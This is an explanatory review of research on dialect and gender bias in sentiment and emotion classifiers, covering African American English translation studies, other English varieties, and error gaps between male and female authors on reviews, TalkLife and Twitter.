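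The features also explain only 20% of the variation in anger labels among in-group annotators, 26% among out-group annotators, 27% for SpanEmo and 17% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's anger labels therefore depend no more on these features overall than the in-group's do, although individual features may affect the two sets of labels differently.

The researchers added three worked examples to the language models' prompt, but average F1 barely changed. The examples were tweets that colleagues who did not speak AAE had misunderstood, with explanations by colleagues who spoke it. The study does not report whether the gap between dialects shrank.

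#### Predicted anger by neighbourhood

The researchers then ran the cheaper tools on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census figures for the county's neighbourhoods. Predicted anger was higher where more residents were African American, with a median correlation of 0.27 across the tools. Predicted joy was slightly lower there, with a correlation of −0.10. The correlations with the white share of residents were −0.51 for anger and 0.27 for joy.

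With a correlation of 0.27, the African American share of residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. The white share is more strongly correlated with predicted anger, which suggests that neighbourhoods with many residents who are neither Black nor white, such as Latino neighbourhoods, also matter.

This is weaker evidence of bias than the annotated sample, because nobody checked how angry the tweets in each neighbourhood were. The figures also leave out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets because of the cost, and include tools that had performed very poorly on the sample. They do show a risk of using such tools to map the well-being of a city's residents. If a tool labels AAE as angry, Black neighbourhoods would look angrier than they are.

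### Sentiment scores and toxicity scores

Emotion detection and toxicity detection are both close to sentiment analysis, but a dialect gap in sentiment analysis may not appear in either of them, or the reverse. Toxicity detection, which identifies rude or abusive language, has received much more attention in research on AAE. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared three sentiment tools with three toxicity tools on the same texts.

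The sentiment tools were VADER and TextBlob, which rely on word lists and rules, and Flair, a trained classifier. The toxicity tools were Google's Perspective and two versions of the open-source program Detoxify, one of which its developers had tried to make less biased. The texts came from three sources:

- 250 AAE and 250 SAE tweets from the TwitterAAE project
- automatic captions of 634 YouTube film reviews, each by one speaker
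- interviews with 142 African American speakers from several regions and 39 white speakers from Ohio

The researchers counted AAE expressions in each text using a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries. They then used a regression to estimate how the count affected each tool's score, controlling for parts of speech and for types of words such as swear words. The table shows which effects were statistically significant. Every significant effect made the score more negative or more toxic.

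| Tool | Twitter | YouTube | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (sentiment) | Yes | Yes | No |
| TextBlob (sentiment) | No | No | No |
| Flair (sentiment) | No | No | Yes |
| Perspective (toxicity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detoxify (toxicity) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detoxify, less biased version (toxicity) | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the nine toxicity tests found an effect, compared with three of the nine sentiment tests. On Twitter, the dialect label had a further effect on all three toxicity tools but on none of the sentiment tools. Toxicity results are therefore a poor guide to how sentiment tools treat AAE. With only 500 tweets, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on sentiment. Controlling for swear words may also have removed part of the dialect's effect, since misjudging friendly swearing is one of the mistakes at issue.

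The count of AAE expressions is a doubtful measure of dialect outside Twitter. YouTube reviews by African American speakers contain 43% more of these expressions than the other reviews, but they are also longer, and both groups average 1.03 expressions per sentence. In the interviews, the averages are 0.96 for African American speakers and 0.97 for white speakers. Many of the dictionary's entries must therefore be ordinary words that also have an AAE meaning, and the program counts them whichever meaning the speaker intended. The AAE tweets do contain more of the expressions than the SAE tweets, 1.49 against 1.04, so the Twitter results are more relevant to dialect.

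Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77% of 243 pairs and fewer in 12%. On YouTube, the figures were 48% and 37% of 568 pairs. They found no suitable pairs on Twitter. These results combine sentiment and toxicity tools. Their threshold for similarity was also loose, so some pairs may differ in content.

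### The same tweet in two dialects

Translating a tweet gives a closer match than searching for similar sentences. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues used a related method in *Darling or Babygirl?* (2018), which tested sentiment tools on pairs of texts with the same intent but different styles. Recent studies use a language model to write the second text in each pair.

AAE that a program generates from SAE can sound artificial, as in this example from *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark of English dialects: "All da red fruits growin' in Ben's yard got some Vitamin C." Translating real AAE tweets into SAE keeps the AAE authentic, though the translation can still change the meaning.

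Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 AAE tweets of more than ten words into SAE. Four language models then labelled both versions as positive, neutral or negative. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each gave the two versions different labels for 21% of the tweets, Phi-3-medium for 22% and Claude 3 Haiku for 28%.

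Part of this disagreement comes from the translations. One tweet advises people not to be "such a bitch" about things, and the translation uses "so difficult", which is milder in any dialect. In another tweet, the writer thanks God for waking her up and asks for strength because people are "irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled the tweet negative and its SAE translation positive. Both versions contain the same thanks and complaint, so the different labels suggest that the model is sensitive to wording. But either label is defensible, and the study has no human labels to check them against.

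#### A check for translation errors

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) repeats the experiment with 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE and adds a check on the translations:

1. A Gemini model translates each AAE tweet into SAE.
2. The same model translates the SAE version back into AAE.
3. The language model under test labels the sentiment of all three versions.
4. The researchers keep only tweets whose original and back-translated versions get the same label. They also require that native speakers found the back-translation natural.
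5. They count how often the SAE version of these tweets gets a different label.

If the first translation loses part of the meaning, the back-translation will usually lack it too. If the label also changes in the back-translation, step 4 excludes the tweet. The check can fail if the translator removes a swear word in step 1 and adds a similar one in step 2 because it associates swearing with AAE.

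Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the examples. In 90.9% of cases, all three agreed on whether the AAE and SAE versions expressed the same sentiment.

The table shows how often the label changed, but the middle column is an estimate. The study reports how often all three labels matched, and dividing that rate by the share of kept tweets whose SAE label also matched gives roughly how often the two AAE versions agreed.

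| Model | Original AAE and SAE | Original and back-translated AAE (estimate) | Original AAE and SAE, kept tweets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 15% | 3% | 13% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 19% | 5% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 21% | 8% | 19% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 22% | 4% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 51% | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 53% | 47% | 48% |

For the first four models, translating a tweet from AAE to SAE changed the label about 2.5 to 6 times as often as rewriting it within AAE did. This is good evidence that their sentiment labels depend on dialect, because the AAE rewrites were back-translations that went through the translator twice, while the SAE versions went through it only once.

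The last two models, by contrast, changed their labels for nearly half the tweets even when both versions were in AAE, so most of their inconsistency has little to do with dialect. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was far more consistent in the earlier study, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers. The study's headline range of 13% to 48% therefore overstates the effect of dialect on a model that is working properly, and 13% to 21% is a better summary.

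If two versions express the same sentiment but get different labels, at least one label is wrong, but measuring consistency alone does not show which. The researchers also ran a RoBERTa sentiment model made for Twitter on the AAE and SAE versions, and the full results show the direction in which its labels differ.

| Label of the AAE version | SAE version negative | SAE version neutral | SAE version positive |
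|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 7,268 | 848 | 357 |
| Neutral | 833 | 3,832 | 949 |
| Positive | 87 | 171 | 3,134 |

The model called 25.4% of the tweets positive in SAE but only 19.4% in AAE. Of the tweets it called positive in SAE, it also called only 71% positive in AAE, whereas 92% of those it called positive in AAE were also labeled positive in SAE. It called similar shares negative, 46.8% in SAE and 48.5% in AAE. The main effect is that the model misses positive feeling in AAE, much as GPT-4o-mini and SpanEmo missed joy in the Los Angeles tweets. Alternatively, the translator may make tweets more polite and therefore more positive. The researchers do not report this model's labels for the back-translations, which would help to decide between these explanations.

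Both translation studies leave out short tweets, which are common among AA-aligned tweets. An unfamiliar word probably hurts accuracy more in a short tweet, because a program has less context. The studies also don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The six models in the newer study date from 2024 and 2025, and all are small enough to be well behind the best commercial models.

#### An attempt to reduce the difference

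*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tests activation steering, a remedy that changes a model's internal numbers as it runs and requires no retraining. The researchers averaged the difference in these numbers between AAE texts and their SAE translations, then added a multiple of that average at the four layers that seemed to matter most for dialect.

Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a test tweet the same sentiment label in 74% of cases before steering and 86% afterwards. Across the six models, steering raised agreement by 4 to 14 percentage points, while a light form of retraining raised it by at most 5. However, a model can become more consistent by making the same mistake in both dialects, and the researchers did not compare the steered labels with human ones. The evidence is better for the method's main purpose, which was to stop models from continuing AAE text in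 SAE. Native speakers judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original text in 10%.

### How wording leads to errors

The studies above mostly measure the size of the difference. Individual examples help to explain how it arises, although few experiments separate the causes.

#### Missing words and unfamiliar spellings

A program like VADER looks up each word's score in a list, adds up the scores and adjusts for things such as negation. It ignores words that are not on the list. If the list contains *cool* but not the spelling *coo*, the program labels "this song coo" neutral. According to Resende and colleagues, more than 18% of the words in the AAE tweets they used are missing from a standard English dictionary. Many are spellings that follow pronunciation, such as *ova* for "over".

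When a spelling is not in its vocabulary, a language model breaks the word into smaller pieces rather than ignoring it, and estimates the meaning from those pieces and the context. The estimate is better if the spelling appeared often in the training data, and De Timmerman and colleagues note that AAE is underrepresented in training data.

Missing words should mainly change positive or negative labels to neutral. The RoBERTa results fit this for positive tweets. Of the 1,306 tweets that RoBERTa labeled positive in SAE but not in AAE, 73% became neutral and 27% negative.

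*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models also answer questions less accurately when the questions are rewritten in AAE or Singaporean English, and that the rewritten wording is harder for a model to predict. On questions the models had answered correctly in SAE, accuracy in these two dialects was 5 to 16 points lower on one benchmark and 7 to 20 points lower on another. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the loss, since some correct answers are lucky guesses that any rewording would undo.

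Unusual spelling can also lead a tool to rate a harmless sentence as toxic. Resende and colleagues compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". Detoxify's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Flair's sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, fell only from 1.00 to 0.91. VADER and TextBlob scored both sentences as neutral because they found no sentiment in either, so their matching scores don't show that they handle the two spellings fairly.

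#### Familiar words with another meaning

A program can misinterpret a word even when it is in the program's vocabulary. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research on "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but African Americans often use as banter. They also describe augmentation, in which speakers add words to make a phrase more entertaining. For example, "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed", and a program may treat the added insult as literal.

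A classifier trained mostly on hostile uses of *fool* will tend to misread the word in banter. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi et al., 2025) reports a general form of this problem in language models, which tend to tie particular words or situations to a fixed emotion when they label social media posts. The paper is not specifically about African American English, but a fixed association will do more harm to writers who use a word differently from most of the training data.

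#### Reclaimed terms

A reclaimed term is a slur that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostility. Another of Resende and colleagues' pairs begins with "All my friends on the porch and never in the house". The AAE version replaces *friends* with a form of the n-word and respells *never* and *in the*. Flair's score drops from 0.98 to −0.73, which rates a friendly remark as clearly negative. The spelling of "Cant fuhgit you" had changed Flair's score only slightly, which suggests that the term causes most of the drop.

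Removing such words from a tool's list of negative terms would not solve the problem, because the same word can be an attack when someone else uses it, and a text-only program has no information about who is speaking to whom. Human readers have a similar difficulty. In the Los Angeles study, the n-word was the feature most strongly linked to the out-group's emotion labels.

#### Grammar

There is less evidence that AAE grammar by itself causes sentiment errors. In the Los Angeles regressions, a missing third-person *-s*, as in "he say", was one of the three features most strongly linked to both the out-group's and the tools' labels. The missing *-s* has no emotional meaning, so a tool that responds to it is probably using it as a sign of something else, such as the kind of text it usually occurs in.

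The feature most strongly linked to in-group labels was *done* marking completed action, as in "she done left already". In-group annotators saw much less sadness in tweets with this feature, while out-group annotators saw slightly more. The construction may convey an attitude that outsiders miss. But it is rare, so a handful of tweets could have produced the result.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* identifies negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", as the grammatical feature most closely linked to models' preference for SAE, meaning that they assign a higher probability to SAE continuations of a sentence. It did not break down changes in sentiment labels by feature, so it does not show that negative concord causes sentiment errors. A direct test would change one construction at a time in tweets by AAE speakers and ask other speakers whether the feeling had changed.

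### Other varieties

Tools also do worse on varieties other than African American English (AAE). *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a collection of ten language tasks in 281 varieties, reports substantial performance gaps between standard and non-standard varieties. Its sentiment data cover dialects of languages other than English.

*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) compares Australian, British and Indian English, using Google reviews and Reddit comments rather than tweets. Native speakers labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, and the researchers trained nine language models separately on each variety. The table gives the average macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models tested on the variety they were trained on.

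| Texts and task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google reviews, sentiment | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Reddit comments, sentiment | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Reddit comments, sarcasm | 62 | 58 | 56 |

The gap between Indian and Australian English on Google reviews probably has more to do with the models' original training than with the labelled data. The Indian training set had 1,648 reviews and the Australian one only 946, so a shortage of labelled examples did not cause the gap. The share of positive reviews was also nearly the same, at 75% for the Indian set and 73% for the Australian one.

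However, the Indian reviews were shorter, averaging 44 words against 64 for the Australian ones, which gives a model less text to base its prediction on. Some of the Indian Reddit comments also mix English with other languages.

Srirag and colleagues had one main annotator per variety, so the annotator changes along with the language in their comparison, as in the Los Angeles one. They checked the labels by having a second native speaker annotate 50 texts from each variety. Agreement on sentiment was 0.61 for Australian English, 0.65 for Indian English and 0.79 for British English. The Indian labels were about as reliable as the Australian ones, so unreliable labels are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

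## Error gaps between male and female authors

Almost all measurements of how accurately sentiment tools classify texts by men and women come from outside Twitter. The main sources are TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants, and posts on TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel. On both sites, authors label their own texts with a star rating or a mood, so researchers can count a tool's errors without having other people label the texts.

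### Two opposite predictions

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, give reasons to expect more errors for either gender.

Machine-learning programs often do worse on data from women, probably because they are trained on less of it. In media datasets, for example, men are cited three times as often as women. If most annotators are men, they may also misread women's texts, and a program trained on their labels will learn the same mistakes.

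The opposite prediction is that programs will make more errors on text written by men. Psychological studies have found that women express emotion more, especially positive emotion, and that men have more difficulty describing their feelings. A message like "Well, that's that" after a break-up contains few clues to the writer's feelings for a program to detect.

Both effects could exist at once, in which case a measured gap would be only the difference between them. Adding more women's texts to the training data should help if they are too scarce, but changing the mix of authors should matter much less if the problem is that men's texts contain fewer signs of feeling.

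### Hotel and restaurant reviews

Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, used TripAdvisor reviews by UK residents to test a sentiment analysis program based on a word list. The program detected men's sentiment less well than women's, which Thelwall attributes to men expressing sentiment less explicitly. Adapting the word list to each gender produced no significant improvement.

A companion study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), tested whether programs that learn from examples have the same problem. Such a program can also use words that don't name feelings. For example, it could learn that "cold chips" goes with a low rating even if the reviewer never mentions being annoyed.

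The program had to predict each reviewer's rating on a five-point scale. Thelwall used equal numbers of reviews at every rating, so a tendency for one gender to give higher ratings could not produce the gap. No reviewer appeared more than once in a dataset. Thelwall compared programs trained on men's reviews, on women's reviews and on a mixture.

The study reports correlations between predicted and actual ratings rather than accuracy. For three-star hotels, the program trained on 4,000 mixed reviews reached a correlation of about 0.78 on women's reviews and 0.76 on men's, so its predictions accounted for about 61% of the variation in women's ratings and 58% in men's. Across the three kinds of training data, the correlations ranged from 0.775 to 0.78 for women and from 0.745 to 0.76 for men.

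Even the program trained only on men's reviews did better on women's reviews, so a shortage of women's texts in the training data cannot explain the gap. The other hotel and restaurant datasets showed nearly the same pattern.

With up to 4,000 training reviews, predictions for each gender were usually most accurate, by a small margin, when the program had learned only from that gender's reviews. With 8,000, same-gender training was no longer best for either gender. Doubling the data by including both genders always helped more than matching the gender. For example, a program trained on 2,000 mixed reviews always did better on men's reviews than one trained on 1,000 reviews by men.

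Training on men's reviews did not close the gap, although it should have if men expressed their opinions indirectly but consistently. This suggests that men's reviews are also harder to predict for some other reason. Their wording may vary more, or their ratings may match their comments less closely. Their reviews may also be shorter, and Thelwall did not control for length.

Thelwall inferred gender from first names using US census data, and discarded about 70% of the reviews because the name was too short or ambiguous. The method is over 90% accurate on the rest. If a tenth of each group were mislabelled, the measured gap would be about a fifth too small, so the true difference in correlation would still be only about 0.025.

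### Moods on TalkLife

TalkLife users attach a mood to each post and can state their gender in their profile. Smirnov and colleagues obtained 6.6 million posts from 2011 to 2019. They selected 16 of the site's 64 mood tags, kept users who had given their gender as male or female, and removed very short and very long posts. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people.

The researchers grouped the tags into five emotions. They counted sadness, anger and fear as negative, and affection and happiness as positive. They then ran nine classifiers, including VADER and two other word-based tools, and converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. They had pre-registered this part of the study, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose the comparisons after seeing the results.

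The study separates two kinds of error:

- A valence error reverses the sentiment, for example by calling a sad post positive.
- A salience error misses the sentiment by calling the post neutral.

The valence and salience error rates each exclude the other kind of error. Suppose a tool labels 60 of 100 sad posts negative, 15 positive and 25 neutral. Its valence error is 15 out of 75, or 20%, because the neutral answers do not count. Its salience error is 25 out of 85, or 29%. The two rates do not add up to the total error, which is 40%.

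The table shows how often the valence error was significantly higher for one gender.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

Salience errors were also generally higher for men's posts, and by a wider margin. One word list seemed to miss more negative feeling in women's posts, but the difference did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

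Smirnov and colleagues also tried nine open language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and all of them made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. They call these tests exploratory because they were not in the pre-registered plan. To protect users' privacy, they did not send posts to outside services, so the largest commercial models remain untested.

The direction of the result is clear, but the 207 comparisons in the table are not fully independent, because they all use the same posts and the 16 mood tags are subdivisions of the broader categories. If men's posts on this site are unusually ambiguous, every classifier will do worse on them. The significance tests also treat posts as independent, although each person wrote about 12 on average. With this much data, even small gaps can be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more than the number that are significant.

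#### A mood tag is not always in the text

A self-label records what an author chose to report, but the text of the post may not express it. Someone who tags a post "lonely" and writes "Anyone awake?" may be sincere, yet a program that sees only the text can reasonably label it neutral. If men write more posts like this, the gap in salience errors may reflect information missing from the text rather than the program misreading it.

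People may also choose tags carelessly or as a joke. If one gender's tags are wrong more often, this can create a false gap in error rates, as with emoji-derived labels. The study does not estimate how often either gender's tags are wrong.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the bias might come from human annotators. If annotators misread men's texts, they would label them wrongly, and programs trained on those labels would repeat the mistakes. To check this, they used enISEAR, a dataset that Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) introduced in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*.

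Troiano and colleagues created it in two steps:

1. They gave people in the UK and Ireland one of seven emotions and asked them to complete a sentence such as "I felt joy when…" with an event from their own lives. The writers also stated their gender.
2. They removed the word for the emotion and asked five other people which of the seven emotions the writer had most likely felt.

The result was 423 descriptions by men and 578 by women. The annotators were not told the writers' gender.

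| Way of counting | Errors on men's texts | Errors on women's texts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label separately | 27.8% | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| One majority label per text | 23.4% | 18.2% | 5.2 |

The first difference has a p-value of 0.001, but this overstates the evidence because the test counts five labels for the same sentence separately. Using the majority labels is fairer and gives a p-value of 0.047, with a margin of error that extends from almost no difference to about 10 points.

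Some emotions were much harder to recognise than others, but differences in the mix of emotions between men's and women's texts did not produce a gap in errors. Based on a calculation from Troiano and colleagues' figures, majority labels would be wrong slightly less often for men's texts (21%) than for women's (22%) if each emotion were equally easy to recognise in both.

However, the annotators' mistakes differed from the valence errors on TalkLife. They often mistook shame for guilt or disgust for anger, which are all negative emotions. Of the 715 labels for descriptions of joy, only 6 were wrong. The check therefore supports the idea that people find men's emotions harder to identify precisely, but it provides little evidence on whether they confuse men's good moods with bad ones.

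The higher error on men's posts has two possible explanations. Annotators may lack skill at reading men's texts, or the texts may contain less information, which would make them harder for both people and programs. Word lists help to distinguish these explanations because a tool like VADER looks up words and does not learn from labelled messages. The word lists also made more valence errors on men's posts, so mislabelled training texts cannot be the whole cause.

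#### The model trained on TweetEval

Mislabelled texts could still make the gap worse for some classifiers. Smirnov and colleagues tested several classifiers on TalkLife, including Twitter-RoBERTa, which they cite from the TweetNLP toolkit. According to Hugging Face's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), the version in that toolkit was trained on about 124 million tweets and then trained further on TweetEval's sentiment data. Smirnov and colleagues do not list the training data of the other classifiers, so their study does not show how many share this source.

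Crowd annotators produced TweetEval's sentiment labels for SemEval-2017. If they misread men's tweets, a model trained on their labels could learn the same misreadings and be scored as correct on the test set. Adding author gender to TweetEval would then reveal only part of the gap. TalkLife avoids this problem because its users label their own posts, but those posts are unlike the news and product comments in SemEval.

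### How an error gap distorts comparisons between groups

Researchers often run a classifier on two sets of posts and compare the share of each that expresses some emotion. If the classifier makes different errors on the two sets, groups with identical feelings can look different.

Let f be the share of posts that express the emotion in both groups, e the error rate for women and d the extra error for men. The classifier detects the emotion in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − d) of men's. The apparent relative difference is

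f(1 − e) / f(1 − e − d) − 1 = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

The share f cancels out. If e is 0.30 and d is 0.05, an all-female sample would appear 7.7% more emotional than an all-male one (0.70 / 0.65 − 1).

Smirnov and colleagues calculated this figure for each combination of classifier and mood tag. It reached 50% at its highest and exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations. The table gives averages across the classifiers for selected tags. The last column shows what each average would mean if a tool detected the mood in 70% of women's posts.

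| Mood tag | Average apparent difference | Men's posts detected, if 70% of women's are |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% | 57% |
| Furious | 16.6% | 60% |
| Lonely | 15.5% | 61% |
| Happy | 9.7% | 64% |
| Sad | 8.6% | 64% |
| Angry | 5.3% | 66% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% | 67% |

The small gaps for "angry" and "annoyed" fit the idea that men express anger more openly than other feelings. Thelwall cites a study of 75,000 Facebook users in which men's posts contained more anger, while women used more words for positive emotion, anxiety and sadness. But "furious" has one of the largest gaps, so this idea can't fully explain the pattern.

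#### Mixed samples

The formula compares a sample of only women with one of only men. Most real comparisons are less extreme. Suppose women write 60% of the posts in one sample and 40% in the other, with the same error rates of 30% and 35%. The tool then detects 68% of the emotional posts in the first sample and 67% in the second, an apparent difference of 1.5% rather than 7.7%. Even with detection rates of 75% and 50%, for which the formula gives its maximum of 50%, the difference between these mixed samples would be about 8%.

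For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 20% rise in expressed anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. A modest change in who was posting could easily explain a rise of a few per cent, but only part of increases this large.

#### False detections

The formula also leaves out posts in which a tool detects an emotion that is not there. Suppose 20% of posts by each gender are sad, and a tool detects 70% of the sad posts by women and 65% of those by men. The apparent difference then depends on how many other posts the tool wrongly labels as sad.

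| Other posts wrongly called sad | Women's posts called sad | Men's posts called sad | Women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 13.0% | 7.7% higher |
| 10% for both genders | 22.0% | 21.0% | 4.8% higher |
| 10% for women, 12% for men | 22.0% | 22.6% | 2.7% lower |

In the last row, men seem sadder even though the tool misses more of their sadness. This could well happen in practice, because men's higher valence error means that tools more often label their positive posts negative, which makes men seem more negative. The published range therefore measures how much missed emotion could distort a comparison, and the total distortion could be smaller or even in the opposite direction.

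Thelwall suggests multiplying men's results by a correction factor. In the simple example this would be 0.70 / 0.65, or about 1.08. Using it requires knowing each author's gender, and the right factor differs between emotions and probably between platforms. It can correct a total without identifying the posts a tool missed, so it would not help a support service looking for people in distress.

### The gender of people mentioned in a text

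The Equity Evaluation Corpus tests for bias about the people a text mentions, not bias against its authors. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built its 8,640 sentences from 11 templates for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). Seven templates contain a word for an emotion, as in "My daughter feels devastated", and four are neutral, as in "I saw him in the market". They filled in each template with male and female names or phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter". Half of the names were associated with African Americans and half with European Americans.

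"Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems" analyzes 219 submissions to a competition on emotion in tweets. Each submission scored every sentence from 0 to 1 for one emotion or for valence, meaning how positive the sentence is.

About 76% of the submissions consistently scored one gender higher, and about 85% consistently scored one race higher. The rest showed no significant difference. The table shows how many submissions scored each group higher on each task.

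| Score | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The results are more consistent for race than for gender. Most systems scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and those with European American names higher for joy. The gender results are mixed, though more systems scored sentences about women higher for joy, anger and valence, and sentences about men higher for fear.

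The average differences were small, at 0.03 or less, but changing the gender in one sentence could move a score by as much as 0.34. The largest differences by race were smaller, partly because each race score was an average over 20 names, while most gender comparisons used a single pair of sentences. Averaging reduces chance variation, which makes extreme differences rarer and small consistent ones easier to detect.

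Some of the bias came from the training tweets. A simple classifier trained only on the competition's tweets also gave slightly different scores to men and women, so certain words for men or women must have appeared more often in tweets with particular emotions.

These results do not measure errors on texts by men and women. The sentences have no correct scores, and the researchers wrote all the templates. A system could add 0.02 to the score of every sentence about a woman and still be equally accurate on texts by men and women. The race results likewise come from names in SAE sentences, so they do not measure how systems handle AAE. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that they did not compare accuracy on texts by different groups, and they list that comparison as future work.

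In the more recent *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained one model on captions describing only men and another on captions describing only women. The two models predicted markedly different emotions for the same 1,000 captions, after the researchers removed any sign of gender from them. The gender of the people described in training text can therefore affect a model's predictions, but this study also did not compare captions by male and female writers.

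### What is known about Twitter

No published study seems to report a sentiment tool's error rates separately for male and female Twitter authors. The closest work tests whether giving classifiers information about the author's gender improves their overall scores.

Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, looked for words that women and men use with different sentiment. In English tweets, women were more likely to use "weakness" positively, as in "Chocolate is my weakness!", while men were more likely to use it negatively. A classifier that does not know the author's gender has to treat the word the same way for both.

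The researchers gave their classifiers separate counts of sentiment words for women's usage and men's usage. The English scores below are F1 on a 0–100 scale.

| Task and classifier | Without gender | With gender |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or neutral, logistic regression | 60 | 63 |
| Opinion or neutral, support vector machine | 68 | 68 |
| Positive or negative, logistic regression | 80 | 82 |
| Positive or negative, support vector machine | 82 | 83 |

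When the researchers assigned the words to genders at random, accuracy in English was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than with the real assignments. This suggests that the small gains came from real differences in how women and men use words. Adding only the author's gender to the classifier's input did not produce significant gains, because the classifier also needed information about which words women and men use differently.

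*Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015) found an even smaller effect in reviews on Trustpilot, a website for rating companies. Using separate classifiers for men and women raised the average F1 across five countries from 61.92 to 62.16. The score rose slightly for the United States and fell slightly for the United Kingdom, and only the gain for Denmark was statistically significant.

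These pooled scores do not show whether a tool made more mistakes on men's or women's texts. Small gains from adding gender information do not rule out a gap either, because if men's tweets contain fewer signs of feeling, giving a classifier the author's gender will not supply the missing signs.

Volkova and colleagues could have calculated the gap, since their 2,000 English test tweets have both sentiment and gender labels. But only 943 are clearly positive or negative. If women wrote the same share of those 943 tweets as they did of the whole test set, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy would be about 6 points, too wide to detect a gap like the one in enISEAR. Crowd workers also assigned the sentiment labels, and they may misread some authors more than others.

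#### How far the other results carry over

The reviews, TalkLife posts and written descriptions of events all suggest more errors for men. The same gap is plausible on Twitter, especially since it appears with several kinds of tool. There is also less reason to expect more errors for women on Twitter, because they do not seem to be scarce among people who write tweets. Women wrote 60% of Volkova and colleagues' English test tweets. In *SOLO* (2020), a study of tweets about being alone, they wrote 45% of the general comparison tweets whose author's gender the researchers could infer.

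The size of the gap is much less certain. TalkLife encourages people to write about their emotions, and its users may differ from people who comment publicly on news or football. The difference in explicit language could be small on Twitter. *SOLO* reports 3% more joy words and 1.7% more positive words in women's tweets, with differences of less than 1% for most other emotions. Women might have used more of these words because they wrote about happier things, rather than because they expressed the same feelings more openly.

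Gender labels for Twitter users are often guesses, and wrong labels can also make an error gap look smaller than it is. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018), a study of emotion in tweets, used a classifier that identified users' gender with 86.4% accuracy. If the classifier was equally accurate for women and men and the groups were the same size, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as about 3.6 points.

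In a direct test, people would state their gender and label the feelings in their own tweets. The test would need about 1,900 tweets from each gender, preferably one per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 24% and 28%.
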